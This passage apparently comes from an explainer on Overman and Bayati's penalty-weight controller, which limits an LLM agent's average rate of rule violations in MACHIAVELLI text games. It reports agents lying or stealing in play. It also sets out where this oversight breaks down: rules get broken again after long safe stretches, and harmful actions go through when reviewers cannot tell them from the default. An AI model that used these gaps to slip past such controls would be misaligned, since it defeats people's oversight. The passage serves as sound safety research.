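A guarantee is possible here because a large enough weight always makes the agent choose the default, which would normally be a failure. If an action scores 5 points more than the default and the reviewers' judgments of the two differ by 10, the agent prefers the default once λ exceeds 5/10, or 0.5. The largest such ratio over all states and actions is a threshold, λ*, above which the agent always takes the default. This threshold is finite if there are finitely many states and actions and the reviewers distinguish every other action from the default. If they judge a harmful action exactly as they judge the default, no weight will stop the agent from taking it.

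The rest follows from the update rule. After T steps, λ has changed by η times the total harm minus η times T times the target. By assumption the default does no harm, so above the threshold λ falls, and it can never exceed λ* by more than η. Therefore

average harm ≤ target + (λ* − λ₀ + η) / (ηT)

where λ₀ is the starting weight. The accumulation of errors that causes overshoot in training is also what keeps the long-run average on target. If the feedback arrives up to D steps late, the bound grows by only D/T. A delay can still make λ swing, since the theorem limits only the average.

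The guarantee takes many steps to become useful. With λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and a threshold of 1, the bound after 100 steps is still 11 percentage points above the target.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each reviewed its options for one concern, such as honesty or fairness. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one of the games.

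| Agent | Violation rate | Highest λ reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the default | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The rates came close to their targets. With a target of 15 percent, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without a penalty, and with a target of 5 percent it earned about a quarter less. The penalty weight never grew so large that the agent always took the default.

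The controller's task was easier in the games than it would usually be. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations for each action, and the default was the action with the fewest, so the system had an estimate of the safest option at every step. In many real tasks, nobody knows the safest option, and evidence of harm arrives late or never.

The update also lowers the penalty weight λ after harmless actions. With a target of 5 percent, one fully harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. After a long safe stretch, λ may fall far enough for the agent to break a rule again, and λ rises only after that happens. That may be acceptable for petty theft in a game, but a controller that learns from violations can't prevent the first one. Overman and Bayati consider their method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions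 for those.
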